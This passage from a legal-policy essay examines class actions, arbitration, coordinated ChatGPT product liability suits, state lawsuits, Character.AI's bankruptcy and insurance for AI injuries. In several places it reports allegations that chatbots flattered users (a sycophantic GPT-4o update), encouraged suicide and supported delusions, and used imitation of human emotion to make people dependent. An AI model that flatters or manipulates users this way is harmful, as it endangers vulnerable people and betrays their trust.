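The named claimants must also represent the others fairly (*adequacy*), which they can't do if their interests conflict. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a huge asbestos settlement partly for this reason. People who were already ill wanted generous payments at once, while people who might fall ill later needed the money to last. Members of a class seeking a court order against GPT-4o would also have conflicting interests, because some would want OpenAI to withdraw the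 model and others had complained until OpenAI brought it back.

### Which questions the claimants share

A class that seeks money usually must also satisfy Rule 23(b)(3), which requires that common questions *predominate* over individual ones and that a class action be *superior* to other ways of handling the dispute. The asbestos settlement in *Amchem* also failed the predominance test. Class members had been exposed to different products, in different jobs, over different periods, and some had no symptoms. Suits over chatbot injuries have fewer of these differences, but the remaining ones are serious.

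| Question | Who shares the answer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did this version have the harmful tendency? | Everyone who used it | Tests of the version |
| Was a safer design feasible? | Everyone who used it | Other versions, training records |
| What did the developer know? | People injured at about the same time, in the same way | Internal messages and reports |
| Can the tendency cause this kind of injury? | People with the same kind of injury | Studies of users |
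| Which version did the claimant use, and for how long? | Nobody | Account logs |
| Did the claimant rely on what it told them? | Nobody | Transcript, testimony |
| Did it cause the injury, and what was the loss? | Nobody | Medical records, family, employer |

Predominance, as judges usually apply it, is a poor measure of how much work a class action would save. Suppose 5,000 people claim that one version of a model made them ill. The shared questions would take 20 days of trial, and each person's own questions would take two. A judge who considers the whole class trial would compare 20 shared days with 10,000 individual ones and probably refuse to certify the class. But separate trials would take 22 days each, or 110,000 in total, because each would repeat the shared questions. Deciding those questions once would cut the total by about 91%, to 10,020 days. In practice, no court would hold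 5,000 separate trials, since nearly all the claims would settle.

Differences in state law are another obstacle. A Californian can make the developer prove that its design's benefits outweigh the risks, while a claimant in another state may have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, so a national class would need several sets of jury instructions. A judge can reduce the problem by certifying a class for one state.

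### Why overpayment suits a class better

People who overpaid are better suited to a class action than people who were injured. Suppose the developer of the medicines chatbot advertises that pharmacists check its answers, and none do. Two million Californians subscribe for six months, and a survey shows that the false claim added $3 a month to what people would pay. Each subscriber has lost $18, for a total of $36 million.

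Whether the advertisement was false is a question common to the whole class. Under many consumer statutes, the test is whether it would mislead a reasonable person, so the court does not need two million people to testify about what they believed. The losses can be calculated from billing records. In *Amchem* itself, the Supreme Court said that some consumer fraud cases readily satisfy the predominance test.

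Under *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the survey must measure only the harm caused by the conduct that the court accepts as a basis for class treatment. Cable subscribers in the Philadelphia area had four theories of how Comcast's conduct raised prices, and their expert estimated the combined effect of all four. The trial judge accepted only one theory for class treatment, so the Supreme Court reversed the certification because the estimate didn't isolate the harm from that theory. If the chatbot's subscribers complain about both the pharmacists and a false promise of privacy, their expert should estimate the damages from each separately in case the judge rejects one.

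Class members who want damages in federal court also need *standing*, which means a concrete injury of their own. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals and sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period in question. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 could not recover damages for the false flags, because an error that stays in a file does not hurt anyone's reputation. A user whose chatbot had a dangerous tendency but never showed it is in much the same position. Users who overpaid have a concrete injury, but most people use chatbots for free. State courts are not bound by the federal rule on standing and can be more lenient.

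Lawyers suing OpenAI have filed injury claims individually and proposed class actions over its handling of data. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists five private suits filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. Four were by or for individuals who said ChatGPT had harmed them. The fifth, a proposed class action, concerned OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two other users proposed a class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about who reads their conversations.

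The drawback is that the class recovers only the smaller loss. In the earlier example, the medicines chatbot caused $600 million of injuries a year, and an $18 refund does not compensate for them. Courts often stop people from suing twice over the same events, so a subscriber who takes the refund might also lose the right to sue over a stroke the chatbot caused. The judge should make sure that the judgment or settlement does not bar injury claims.

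### Tesla, Workday and Grok

In August 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, certified a class of Californians who had paid for Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" package. They say Tesla misled them by claiming its cars had all the hardware needed for self-driving. Buyers of most cars see different advertisements, which can keep a court from treating them as a class. But Tesla sold directly to the public and relied heavily on its own website, so Lin thought it reasonable to infer that most of these buyers had seen the claim. Crash victims have to prove many more facts specific to each person. The family of Naibel Benavides Leon, who was killed in Florida by a Tesla on Autopilot, brought its own suit.

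*Mobley v. Workday*, also before Lin, concerns software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success, and that its recommendations discriminate against older people, among others. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a *collective action*, the procedure for federal age-discrimination claims. Unlike members of a Rule 23 class, people must opt in. At this early stage they need only be similarly situated, and Workday can later ask the judge to break up the group.

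Workday objected that employers used its tools in different ways and that applicants had different qualifications. In Lin's view, the applicants all shared the central question of whether the recommendation system disadvantaged applicants over 40. The case differs from *Dukes* because one company's software now does some of the work that Wal-Mart left to its managers. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period.

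A South Carolina woman proposed a class action against xAI in January 2026, alleging that Grok had turned a photograph of her into a sexualised image at another user's request. Causation is much simpler here than in a suicide case, because the image is the injury and xAI may have a record of making it. The women in the class would still differ in how recognisable they were and how much distress they suffered. A federal statute on intimate images avoids the need to measure each woman's distress by letting a victim claim a fixed $150,000, though it is unclear whether the statute covers computer-generated images. If it does, 10,000 victims could claim $1.5 billion.

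### Arbitration clauses

Tesla added an arbitration clause to its contracts in May 2017, and the class includes later buyers only if they opted out of that clause. Such a clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and it usually comes with a waiver of class actions. OpenAI's terms for American users have included both, with 30 days to opt out. Few people read a chatbot's terms, so few opt out.

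In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it advertised as free. California's courts would have refused to enforce the class waiver in their contract. The Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode California's rule, so the couple had to arbitrate alone.

Arbitration clauses most hinder the claims best suited to a class action, such as those of customers who overpaid for a subscription, because all of these customers have accepted the developer's terms. A neighbour attacked by a deluded user has not accepted them, and a child who has can often cancel the contract. States differ on whether a clause binds a dead user's family. Companies other than the developer may also be unable to rely on the clause. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that Microsoft could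 not force a proposed class action by ChatGPT users into arbitration, although the judge dismissed the antitrust claim.

Claimants' lawyers have learned to file thousands of arbitrations at once. The company normally pays most of the fees, so 10,000 claims at $1,500 each in fees would cost it $15 million before any claim was heard. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with 5,010 couriers, as its contract required. Companies have since rewritten their clauses to process such claims in batches. Even when these claimants win, other victims may gain little, because arbitration is usually private. In California, an arbitrator's finding does not bind the company in a later case brought by someone else unless the parties agreed that it would.

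### Deciding one issue for everyone

Rule 23(c)(4) lets a judge certify a class for particular issues only. A jury could decide whether the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 April 2025 had a defective design, whether OpenAI should have known of the defect, and whether the previous version was a feasible alternative. Each user would then sue separately over causation and loss. If the jury found no defect, every class member who had not opted out would lose on that point.

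Federal appeals courts disagree about when judges may certify a class for only some of the issues in a case. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and several others allow such an issue class even if the case as a whole fails the predominance test. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has said that a judge cannot satisfy the test by setting aside individual issues until only common ones remain. The first view seems better for a model-wide failure, since the evidence about the model is expensive and would be nearly identical in every trial.

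Florida's courts did something similar in cigarette litigation. In *Engle v. Liggett Group*, a jury found in 1999 that tobacco companies had been negligent, had sold defective cigarettes and had concealed their dangers. The Florida Supreme Court broke up the class in 2006 but kept those findings, and gave members a year to file their own suits. Thousands did, without having to prove the companies' misconduct again.

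The companies then spent years arguing that the findings were too vague to use. The jury had considered several possible defects and many brands, and its verdict did not specify which defect it had found in which cigarettes. A jury deciding about a model should therefore name the version, the tendency and the dates, because a finding that "ChatGPT was defective" would be open to the same objection. The Seventh Amendment limits federal courts' power to re-examine a jury's findings, so the second jury must avoid reconsidering what the first decided. That is difficult if it has to compare the developer's carelessness with the user's.

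### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

The families suing OpenAI in California have sought to coordinate their separate suits rather than bring a class action. In November 2025, seven sets of claimants asked the state's courts to assign one judge to their suits and an eighth brought by Adam Raine's parents. By the time of the hearing, there were four more suits. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which covers twelve cases from four counties.

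*Coordination* requires much less than a class action. California judges ask whether having one judge hear the cases would promote the ends of justice, considering factors such as shared questions, convenience and the risk of conflicting rulings. The petition cited a dispute over about 600 breast implant cases. A trial judge had refused to coordinate them because they involved different implants, designs, warnings and injuries, but an appeals court reversed that decision because preparing the cases together would still be more efficient. The ChatGPT cases are far more alike than the implant cases were. The claimants' lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to review terabytes of records, most of which would be useful in every case.

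The petition went further and argued that all eight suits involved "the same version" of ChatGPT, GPT-4o, with harms in or after April 2025. The product had the same name in all eight suits, but its weights probably differed. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, almost two weeks before OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update, and Zane Shamblin died that July, long after OpenAI had withdrawn it. OpenAI had also made several earlier updates. This hardly matters for coordination, but a claimant who wants to use another family's test results should first establish from the logs that both users had the same weights.

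OpenAI supported coordination and had good reason to, since one judge can settle its main legal objections for every case, and the order paused most activity until that judge was in place. The Raines and First County Bank, which is suing over the death of a woman killed by her son, opposed it. The Raines had sued ten weeks before the petitioners and stood to lose that head start. The petition and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* show that the law firm Edelson represented both opponents.

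Coordination in a state court does not cover federal cases. The son's estate brought its own suit in federal court, where OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to wait for the bank's case. Daily Journal reports that he refused, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the developer knew about, and these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The question of what OpenAI knew may therefore be common only to claims involving the same kind of injury.

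In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman, who now runs the proceeding, approved four lead lawyers for the claimants, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, and warned them to work together, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is now a defendant too. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central question, and OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, as quoted in National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

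The newer cases may be less alike than the first eight. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several claimants, expects coordination to help with claims about GPT-4o. One of its October cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* quotes his father as believing that talk of philosophy persuaded Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's standard model long before his death. If Mathias was using a later version, his family will need separate evidence of a defect.

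In a coordinated proceeding, each family keeps its own suit and must prove its own loss. A person who never sues gets nothing, but also isn't bound by a defeat. A class would protect more people from missing the deadline to sue, which is an advantage where victims may take years to connect an illness with a chatbot. But for deaths and serious illnesses, where each claim is large enough to attract a lawyer, coordination gets most of the savings of a class without binding one family to the result of another's case.

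### Test trials and the effect of one verdict

After preparing the cases together, a judge often holds a few *bellwether* or test trials. The verdicts bind only the parties to those trials, but they help everyone else estimate what a claim is worth. The closest parallel is the litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health, which includes thousands of claims in a federal proceeding (Bloomberg Government, *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*, 2026) and coordinated cases in California. State juries in New Mexico and California found companies liable in March 2026.

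Differences between individual claimants are still an issue in the California social media trials. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reported that when claimants wanted to combine two of the trials, a lawyer for Meta called them "fundamentally different cases". Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Juries in ChatGPT cases will face similar arguments about other problems in a user's life.

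A handful of trials also gives only a rough estimate of how the remaining claims would turn out. If a judge picks ten cases at random and claimants win four, the 95% confidence interval for the share they would win overall runs from about 12% to 74%. If the lawyers pick the cases, each side will choose its strongest cases, and the results will be even harder to interpret.

A verdict can have a stronger effect through *issue preclusion*, a rule that stops a party from rearguing an issue it has already litigated and lost. In a case that preceded *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the US securities regulator proved that a company had misled its shareholders. In *Parklane*, the Supreme Court let a shareholder who had taken no part in the earlier case use that finding against the company. By the same reasoning, if a jury finds that a version of a model was defectively designed, a later claimant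 injured by that version might not have to prove the defect. She would still have to prove that the defect caused her injury, as she would under the EU directive's recital on products from the same series.

The rule binds only the party that lost. If the developer wins, the next claimant can still argue that the model was defective, because she has not yet had a chance to make her case. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of losing on the defect in any one trial. It then has about a 65% chance of losing at least once in ten trials, and about an 88% chance in 20. If the first loss settled the matter for everyone, a developer with a fairly strong defence would almost always end up paying.

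*Parklane* therefore leaves judges free to stop new plaintiffs from relying on an earlier finding, especially if earlier verdicts conflict. In *Hardy v. Johns-Manville* (1982), a federal appeals court would not let asbestos victims rely on an earlier finding against the manufacturers, because the finding was ambiguous and defendants had won about half of some 70 similar trials. Some states, including Florida, generally don't let people use a finding from a case they weren't part of. A developer can also reduce the risk of a damaging finding by settling its weakest cases before judgment and taking its strongest ones to trial. The settlement in *Garcia*, whatever the reason for it, left no finding for anyone else to use.

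### Suits by state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Each filed in their own state's courts, but they used the same outside lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims.

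The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include products encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice, and supporting delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make people dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

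A state doesn't have to satisfy Rule 23, because it sues in its own name. Under most consumer protection statutes, it can obtain penalties and a court order without proving that any particular person relied on a false statement or was harmed. Arbitration clauses don't stop it either, since it never agreed to them. When a model-wide failure does a little harm to many people, a suit by a state may be the only kind that gets to court.

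The penalties are only loosely related to the harm. Arizona's statute allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A company that made 100 misleading statements and had a million users in Arizona would face at most $1 million if each statement is one violation, but up to $10 billion if each user counts as one. The money also need not go to injured people, who may have to bring their own suits. They might be able to rely on findings from the state's case, as the shareholder did in *Parklane*, provided the state proved something more specific than a misleading advertisement.

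### Settlement pressure and claims too small to bring

Judges have worried for decades that certifying a class can force a company to settle a weak case. The best-known statement of this worry is Judge Richard Posner's in *Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1995). People with haemophilia who had caught HIV from blood products claimed that the manufacturers should have screened donors or treated the blood. The manufacturers had won 12 of the 13 cases tried so far. A trial judge then certified a class to decide whether they had been negligent. Posner estimated that a single jury could expose the manufacturers to $25 billion of liability, and thought they might settle to avoid bankruptcy even though they would probably win. His court ordered the trial judge to undo the certification.

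Suppose 5,000 people each claim $1 million from a developer, and the developer has a 10% chance of losing on the question of whether its model was defective. If 5,000 juries decided independently, the developer would lose about 500 cases and pay $500 million, give or take $40 million. If one jury decided for everyone, the average would still be $500 million, but the developer would face a 10% chance of owing $5 billion. A cautious board would pay well over $500 million to avoid that risk, whether or not the model was defective.

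Posner preferred to let many juries consider the question. But in a model-wide failure, the version either had a defective design or did not, so if 500 juries find a defect and 4,500 don't, at least 500 of the verdicts are wrong. Separate trials make the developer's total liability more predictable, but they don't make any one verdict more accurate. Since 1998, Rule 23(f) has let a company ask an appeals court to review certification immediately, so it no longer has to choose between settling and risking the trial. The manufacturers in *Rhone-Poulenc* settled anyway, for about $100,000 per person, after Posner's court removed the threat of a class trial.

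The usual defense of class actions is that without them, many people would never sue. Posner made this point himself in *Carnegie v. Household International* (2004), a dispute over loans against tax refunds with as many as 17 million possible claimants. He wrote that the alternative to a class action was no suits, since "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

The two opinions are more compatible than they seem. The families in the ChatGPT cases have claims large enough to bring individually, so they can still sue if a court refuses to certify a class. The subscribers who each lost $18 can sue only as a class. The hardest cases involve losses between these two sizes. Somebody who spends a night in hospital after a chatbot's bad advice might have lost $10,000, which is a lot to her but far less than an expert on language models would charge. An overpayment class would give her only a few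 dollars, and no lawyer will file her injury claim. An issue class would help her most, because after a finding of defect she would need only her transcript and her hospital bill. If courts refuse to certify one, the developer may never pay for most injuries of that size, which gives it less reason to spend money on preventing them.

### Representative actions in the EU

Directive (EU) 2020/1828, which has applied since June 2023, requires each EU member state to let approved non-profit bodies, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of consumers. These bodies can seek court orders and compensation for breaches of listed EU laws, including those on product liability and data protection. They can get an order to stop an unlawful practice without proving that any consumer lost money or that the company was at fault.

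Claims for compensation depend more on national law. Member states can include consumers automatically unless they opt out, or require them to sign up, but people who live outside the country where the case is heard must always sign up. The Netherlands generally includes its own residents automatically, while Germany requires consumers to register. If a chatbot's false advertising cost ten million Europeans €18 each, a Dutch association could claim for nearly everyone affected in the Netherlands, but a German one could claim only for consumers who registered, which many might not do for €18.

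The loser normally pays the winner's legal costs, which discourages weak suits but also deters associations with little money. The directive's recitals advise against punitive damages, so a European developer faces less of the pressure to settle that troubled Posner. A final ruling that a company broke the law can serve as evidence in other cases across the EU, but it does not automatically bind the courts hearing them.

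The directive does not remove the need to prove individual harm. A German court can hear consumers' claims together only if they are essentially similar, and claims for refunds meet that condition far more easily than claims over psychosis. EU law on unfair contract terms makes it hard to enforce an arbitration clause against a consumer who did not negotiate it, so European developers are less able to avoid court through their terms of service.

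## When the losses exceed what the developer can pay

A court can order a developer to compensate everyone its model injured, but those people will be paid only if the developer or its insurer has the money. That depends heavily on whether the injuries happen separately or all at once.

### Why a shared fault is hard to insure

Suppose a chatbot injures an average of 400 people a year, at a cost to the developer of $1.5 million each. If the injuries are independent, like most road accidents, the yearly number has a standard deviation of about 20, the square root of 400. The developer can then expect losses of $600 million a year, give or take $30 million. Suppose instead that all the injuries come from a shared fault, which has a 10% chance each year of occurring and injuring 4,000 people. The average is still 400, but the standard deviation is 4,000 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 1,200 injuries, or $1.8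 billion.

A developer with $1 billion could pay the damages in almost any year in the independent world. In the shared-fault world, it would owe nothing in most years and $6 billion in a bad one, when it would pay its $1 billion and go bankrupt. It would pay an average of $100 million a year for an average of $600 million of harm. It might also gain nothing by making the disaster smaller. A safeguard that cut the injuries in a bad year from 4,000 to 1,000 would prevent an average of $450 million of harm a year, but the developer would still owe $1.5 billion in a bad year and go bankrupt.

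Insurers have a similar problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each business has a 10% chance of a claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about 100 claims and will hardly ever see more than 130. If all the businesses use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the insurer has a 10% chance of 1,000 claims and must be able to pay $1 billion. Its investors want a return for keeping that money available. If they want 10% a year and the insurer has no other costs, each business would pay about $103,000 when claims are independent and about $182,000 when the fault is shared, although the average loss per business is $100,000 in both cases.

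Signing up more customers makes independent claims more predictable, but it doesn't help with a shared fault unless the new customers use different models, and there are only a few leading models. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon on the danger that one developer's mistake becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". CSIS draws too sharp a contrast with insurance against hacking, which it thinks was easier to develop because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. In 2024, as CSIS mentions, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused failures at many businesses at once.

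### What insurers cover now

Insurers wrote most current business policies before generative AI became common, so the policies generally cover it without mentioning it. But more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, according to CSIS, which also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. A standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies became available on 1 January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone would remove the cover. Insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

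In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, published a comparison of 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance. It found no cover in 90 of the 112 combinations. That count exaggerates the gap, because an employment disputes policy, for example, isn't meant to pay for a patent claim. Product liability and general liability policies still covered bodily injury and property damage from AI defects. These losses matter most after a model-wide failure, and the new exclusions could remove much of that cover.

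Specialist insurers offer some replacement cover. Armilla AI covers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Munich Re's aiSure pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, so it protects businesses from poor performance more than it protects the people the model hurts. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025. That would pay for 200 injuries at $1.5 million each, or 5% of the injuries in a bad year in the shared-fault world.

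There is less evidence about prices. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for generative AI cover, but this measures demand, not what insurers charge. Insurers have few past losses on which to base prices, and the amounts vary widely. A wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit.

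Small deployers may face the largest gap between what they owe and what they can recover. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a coaching company paid $40,000 in that period and owes an injured client $1.5 million because of a fault in the model's weights. It can recover at most $40,000 from OpenAI under the contract, and its own insurance may exclude claims involving AI. The client never signed that contract, so she can still sue OpenAI directly, which may be her only chance of full payment if the coaching company goes bankrupt.

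OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered *captives*, insurance companies they would own. A captive can set money aside for claims, but unless it buys insurance from other insurers, that money is still the developer's own.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the defendant in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, and by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Because its costs were severe by themselves, the bankruptcy is weak evidence that lawsuits can ruin a developer, but it does show that a developer may have little money left to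 pay claimants.

Investors valued Character.ai at $1 billion in 2023. At the start of December 2026, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the app and its models with a bid of over $32 million, as the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The judge must approve both sales and has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

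That cash and Disney's $20 million would cover about 30 losses of $1.5 million if all of it went to injured users, but other creditors will take some. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are normally paid first, then the costs of the bankruptcy and debts such as recent wages. Injured people usually share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. If $30 million remains, and the company owes $90 million to injured users and $60 million to the other ordinary creditors, each gets 20 cents on the dollar, so a family owed $1.5 million receives $300,000. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain how the company would treat the lawsuits.

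A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses suits against the developer, but suits against other defendants usually continue. A family might still recover from the developer's liability insurer, or from a richer company that contributed to the model, as Garcia alleged Google had.

The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People injured before the sale would then have a claim on the sale money but generally not against the buyer. Bidders pay more for a business without its old lawsuits, which helps the creditors as a group. But the buyer will be running models that may still have the faults people sued over. If the buyer keeps a dangerous model in service, anyone hurt after the sale should be able to sue the buyer for its own conduct.

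The law is less clear for someone who was injured before the sale but only later connects the injury with the chatbot. General Motors sold its business to a new company under a similar order in 2009. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York let owners of cars with faulty ignition switches sue the new company, because the old company knew or should have known about the fault and had not given them proper notice of the sale. The ruling does not bind the Delaware court, but it gives a developer a reason to identify and notify affected users before it sells a model.

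Claimants also need the evidence to survive. Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. This partly addresses an objection from 42 state attorneys general, who wanted to protect users' chats, but a teenager's family may need those chats to prove its case. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, suggests that the court could go further and order the destruction of models built on improperly obtained data. Experts would then have no model to test. A sealed copy of the chats and models, open only to courts, would protect users' privacy and preserve the evidence.

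### Geistfeld's objection to broad strict liability

Broader liability would push more losses onto developers and their insurers. Many scholars still favour it because they think carelessness and defects in AI are too hard to prove. They would make commercial developers pay for every injury their systems cause, and let the developers spread the cost through insurance and prices.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that many injured people already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. Under broad strict liability, they would pay for overlapping cover through the price of the product, which could leave them worse off even if the product became somewhat safer.

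With Fix A, the further training that the risk-utility test requires, the medicines chatbot still injures 100 people a year, at a cost of $150 million. If strict liability led the developer to prevent ten more of those injuries at no expense, the gain would be $15 million, and the developer would owe $135 million for the other 90. If liability insurance and lawyers added 50 cents to each dollar of compensation, users would pay about $68 million in overheads for that $15 million gain.

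If negligence and defect claims are so hard to prove that the developer would never adopt Fix A without strict liability, strict liability would give it a reason to spend the $150 million and prevent $450 million of harm. After $75 million of overheads on the remaining 100 claims, users would be $225 million better off. Geistfeld's argument therefore depends on how well negligence and defect claims work. It is fairly strong if courts adopt a good malfunction doctrine and make developers hand over their records, and weak if they don't.

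The overlap is also smaller than it appears. Health insurers can often reclaim their payments from a successful claimant's award, but at some expense. Health insurance does not replace a dead parent's income, and some victims have no health insurance. If the only aim is to get people paid, though, Geistfeld's point becomes stronger in the shared-fault world. Health insurers collect premiums from millions of people who never use the chatbot, so they could absorb 4,000 injuries more easily than one developer could. But if they bear the loss, the developer has no financial reason to prevent it.

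### Weil's case for punitive damages

LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains that the law imposes strict liability for *abnormally dangerous activities*, which are unusual and carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Examples include blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

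Strict liability alone does not solve the problem of the $6 billion disaster, because a developer with $1 billion pays the same $100 million a year on average whichever rule makes it liable. Weil proposes punitive damages. When a smaller accident shows that a developer was risking a disaster it could not pay for, the court would add a sum to reflect that risk. The developer would pay while it still had money, ideally before the disaster happened.

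In the shared-fault world, the developer leaves an average of $500 million a year in losses unpaid. Suppose the same weakness also causes 20 smaller accidents a year, each causing $1.5 million in losses. To recover the $500 million, courts would have to add $25 million to each award, almost 17 times the compensation for the accident itself.

The Supreme Court has made awards of that size very hard to defend. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it rejected $2 million in punitive damages for a man who had lost $4,000 because BMW had repainted his new car without telling him. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. At nine times compensation, the 20 accidents would produce $270 million, a little over half of what Weil's approach requires.

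*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a more serious obstacle. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, though it may consider the danger to others when deciding how blameworthy the conduct was. Weil's extra sum is a measure of that danger, so a court might still reject it even if the multiple were smaller. State law is also an obstacle because it usually reserves punitive damages for malice or conscious disregard of safety, but a developer can take reasonable care and still run a risk it cannot pay for.

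Twenty separate juries would also have to coordinate. If each charged the developer the whole $500 million, the developer would owe $10 billion. And some disasters may happen before there is any case in which a jury could charge for the risk. For example, a model's first serious accident might be helping someone make a dangerous virus.

Weil has identified a gap, but judges and juries are badly placed to fill it. A legislature could instead charge developers an annual fee based on the estimated risk. The government could collect the fee before anyone is injured and use it to pay compensation later.

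### Insurance requirements, capital and shared funds

The simplest reform is compulsory insurance, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed for developers. Massachusetts introduced it for drivers in 1927, and nearly every other state followed. Compulsory insurance guarantees claimants some money even if the developer is bankrupt, but the law can't usefully require more cover than insurers will sell. If the law required $1 billion of cover and insurers offered only $300 million, developers couldn't comply, and the requirement would in effect ban them from operating.

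Insurers can also insist on precautions, as fire insurers did with buildings. But cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced few security requirements, according to research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS describes. An insurer that covers only the first $300 million also has a weaker incentive to guard against the largest disasters, because it loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $6 billion.

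A minimum capital rule would require the developer to hold a reserve of its own assets that it can't spend or pledge to lenders. A high valuation is no substitute because it can collapse, as Character.AI's did when it fell from $1 billion to about $52 million in winning bids. The rule would also have to stop a developer from putting a risky model into a subsidiary with almost no assets.

An industry fund spreads the loss among developers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) takes vaccine compensation as one possible model. In the American vaccine scheme, a tax on each dose pays for injuries without proof of fault. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a federal scheme for some AI injuries, based on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits replacing the right to sue under state law. Administrators of either kind of scheme would still have to decide whose injuries a chatbot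 caused. The vaccine scheme presumes causation for listed injuries that appear within a set time, but nobody yet has the research to support such a presumption for psychosis in chatbot users.

A fund also takes time to build. At 20 billion conversations a year, a levy of one cent per conversation would raise $200 million annually and take ten years to reach $2 billion. Charging every developer the same levy would make careful developers subsidise careless ones.

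The US nuclear scheme collects most of its compensation money after an accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at a price their owners could afford. Each nuclear site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the roughly 95 US reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Together, the insurance and the owners' payments provide about $16 billion. Above that the owners owe nothing, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap limits what the industry pays without limiting the harm.

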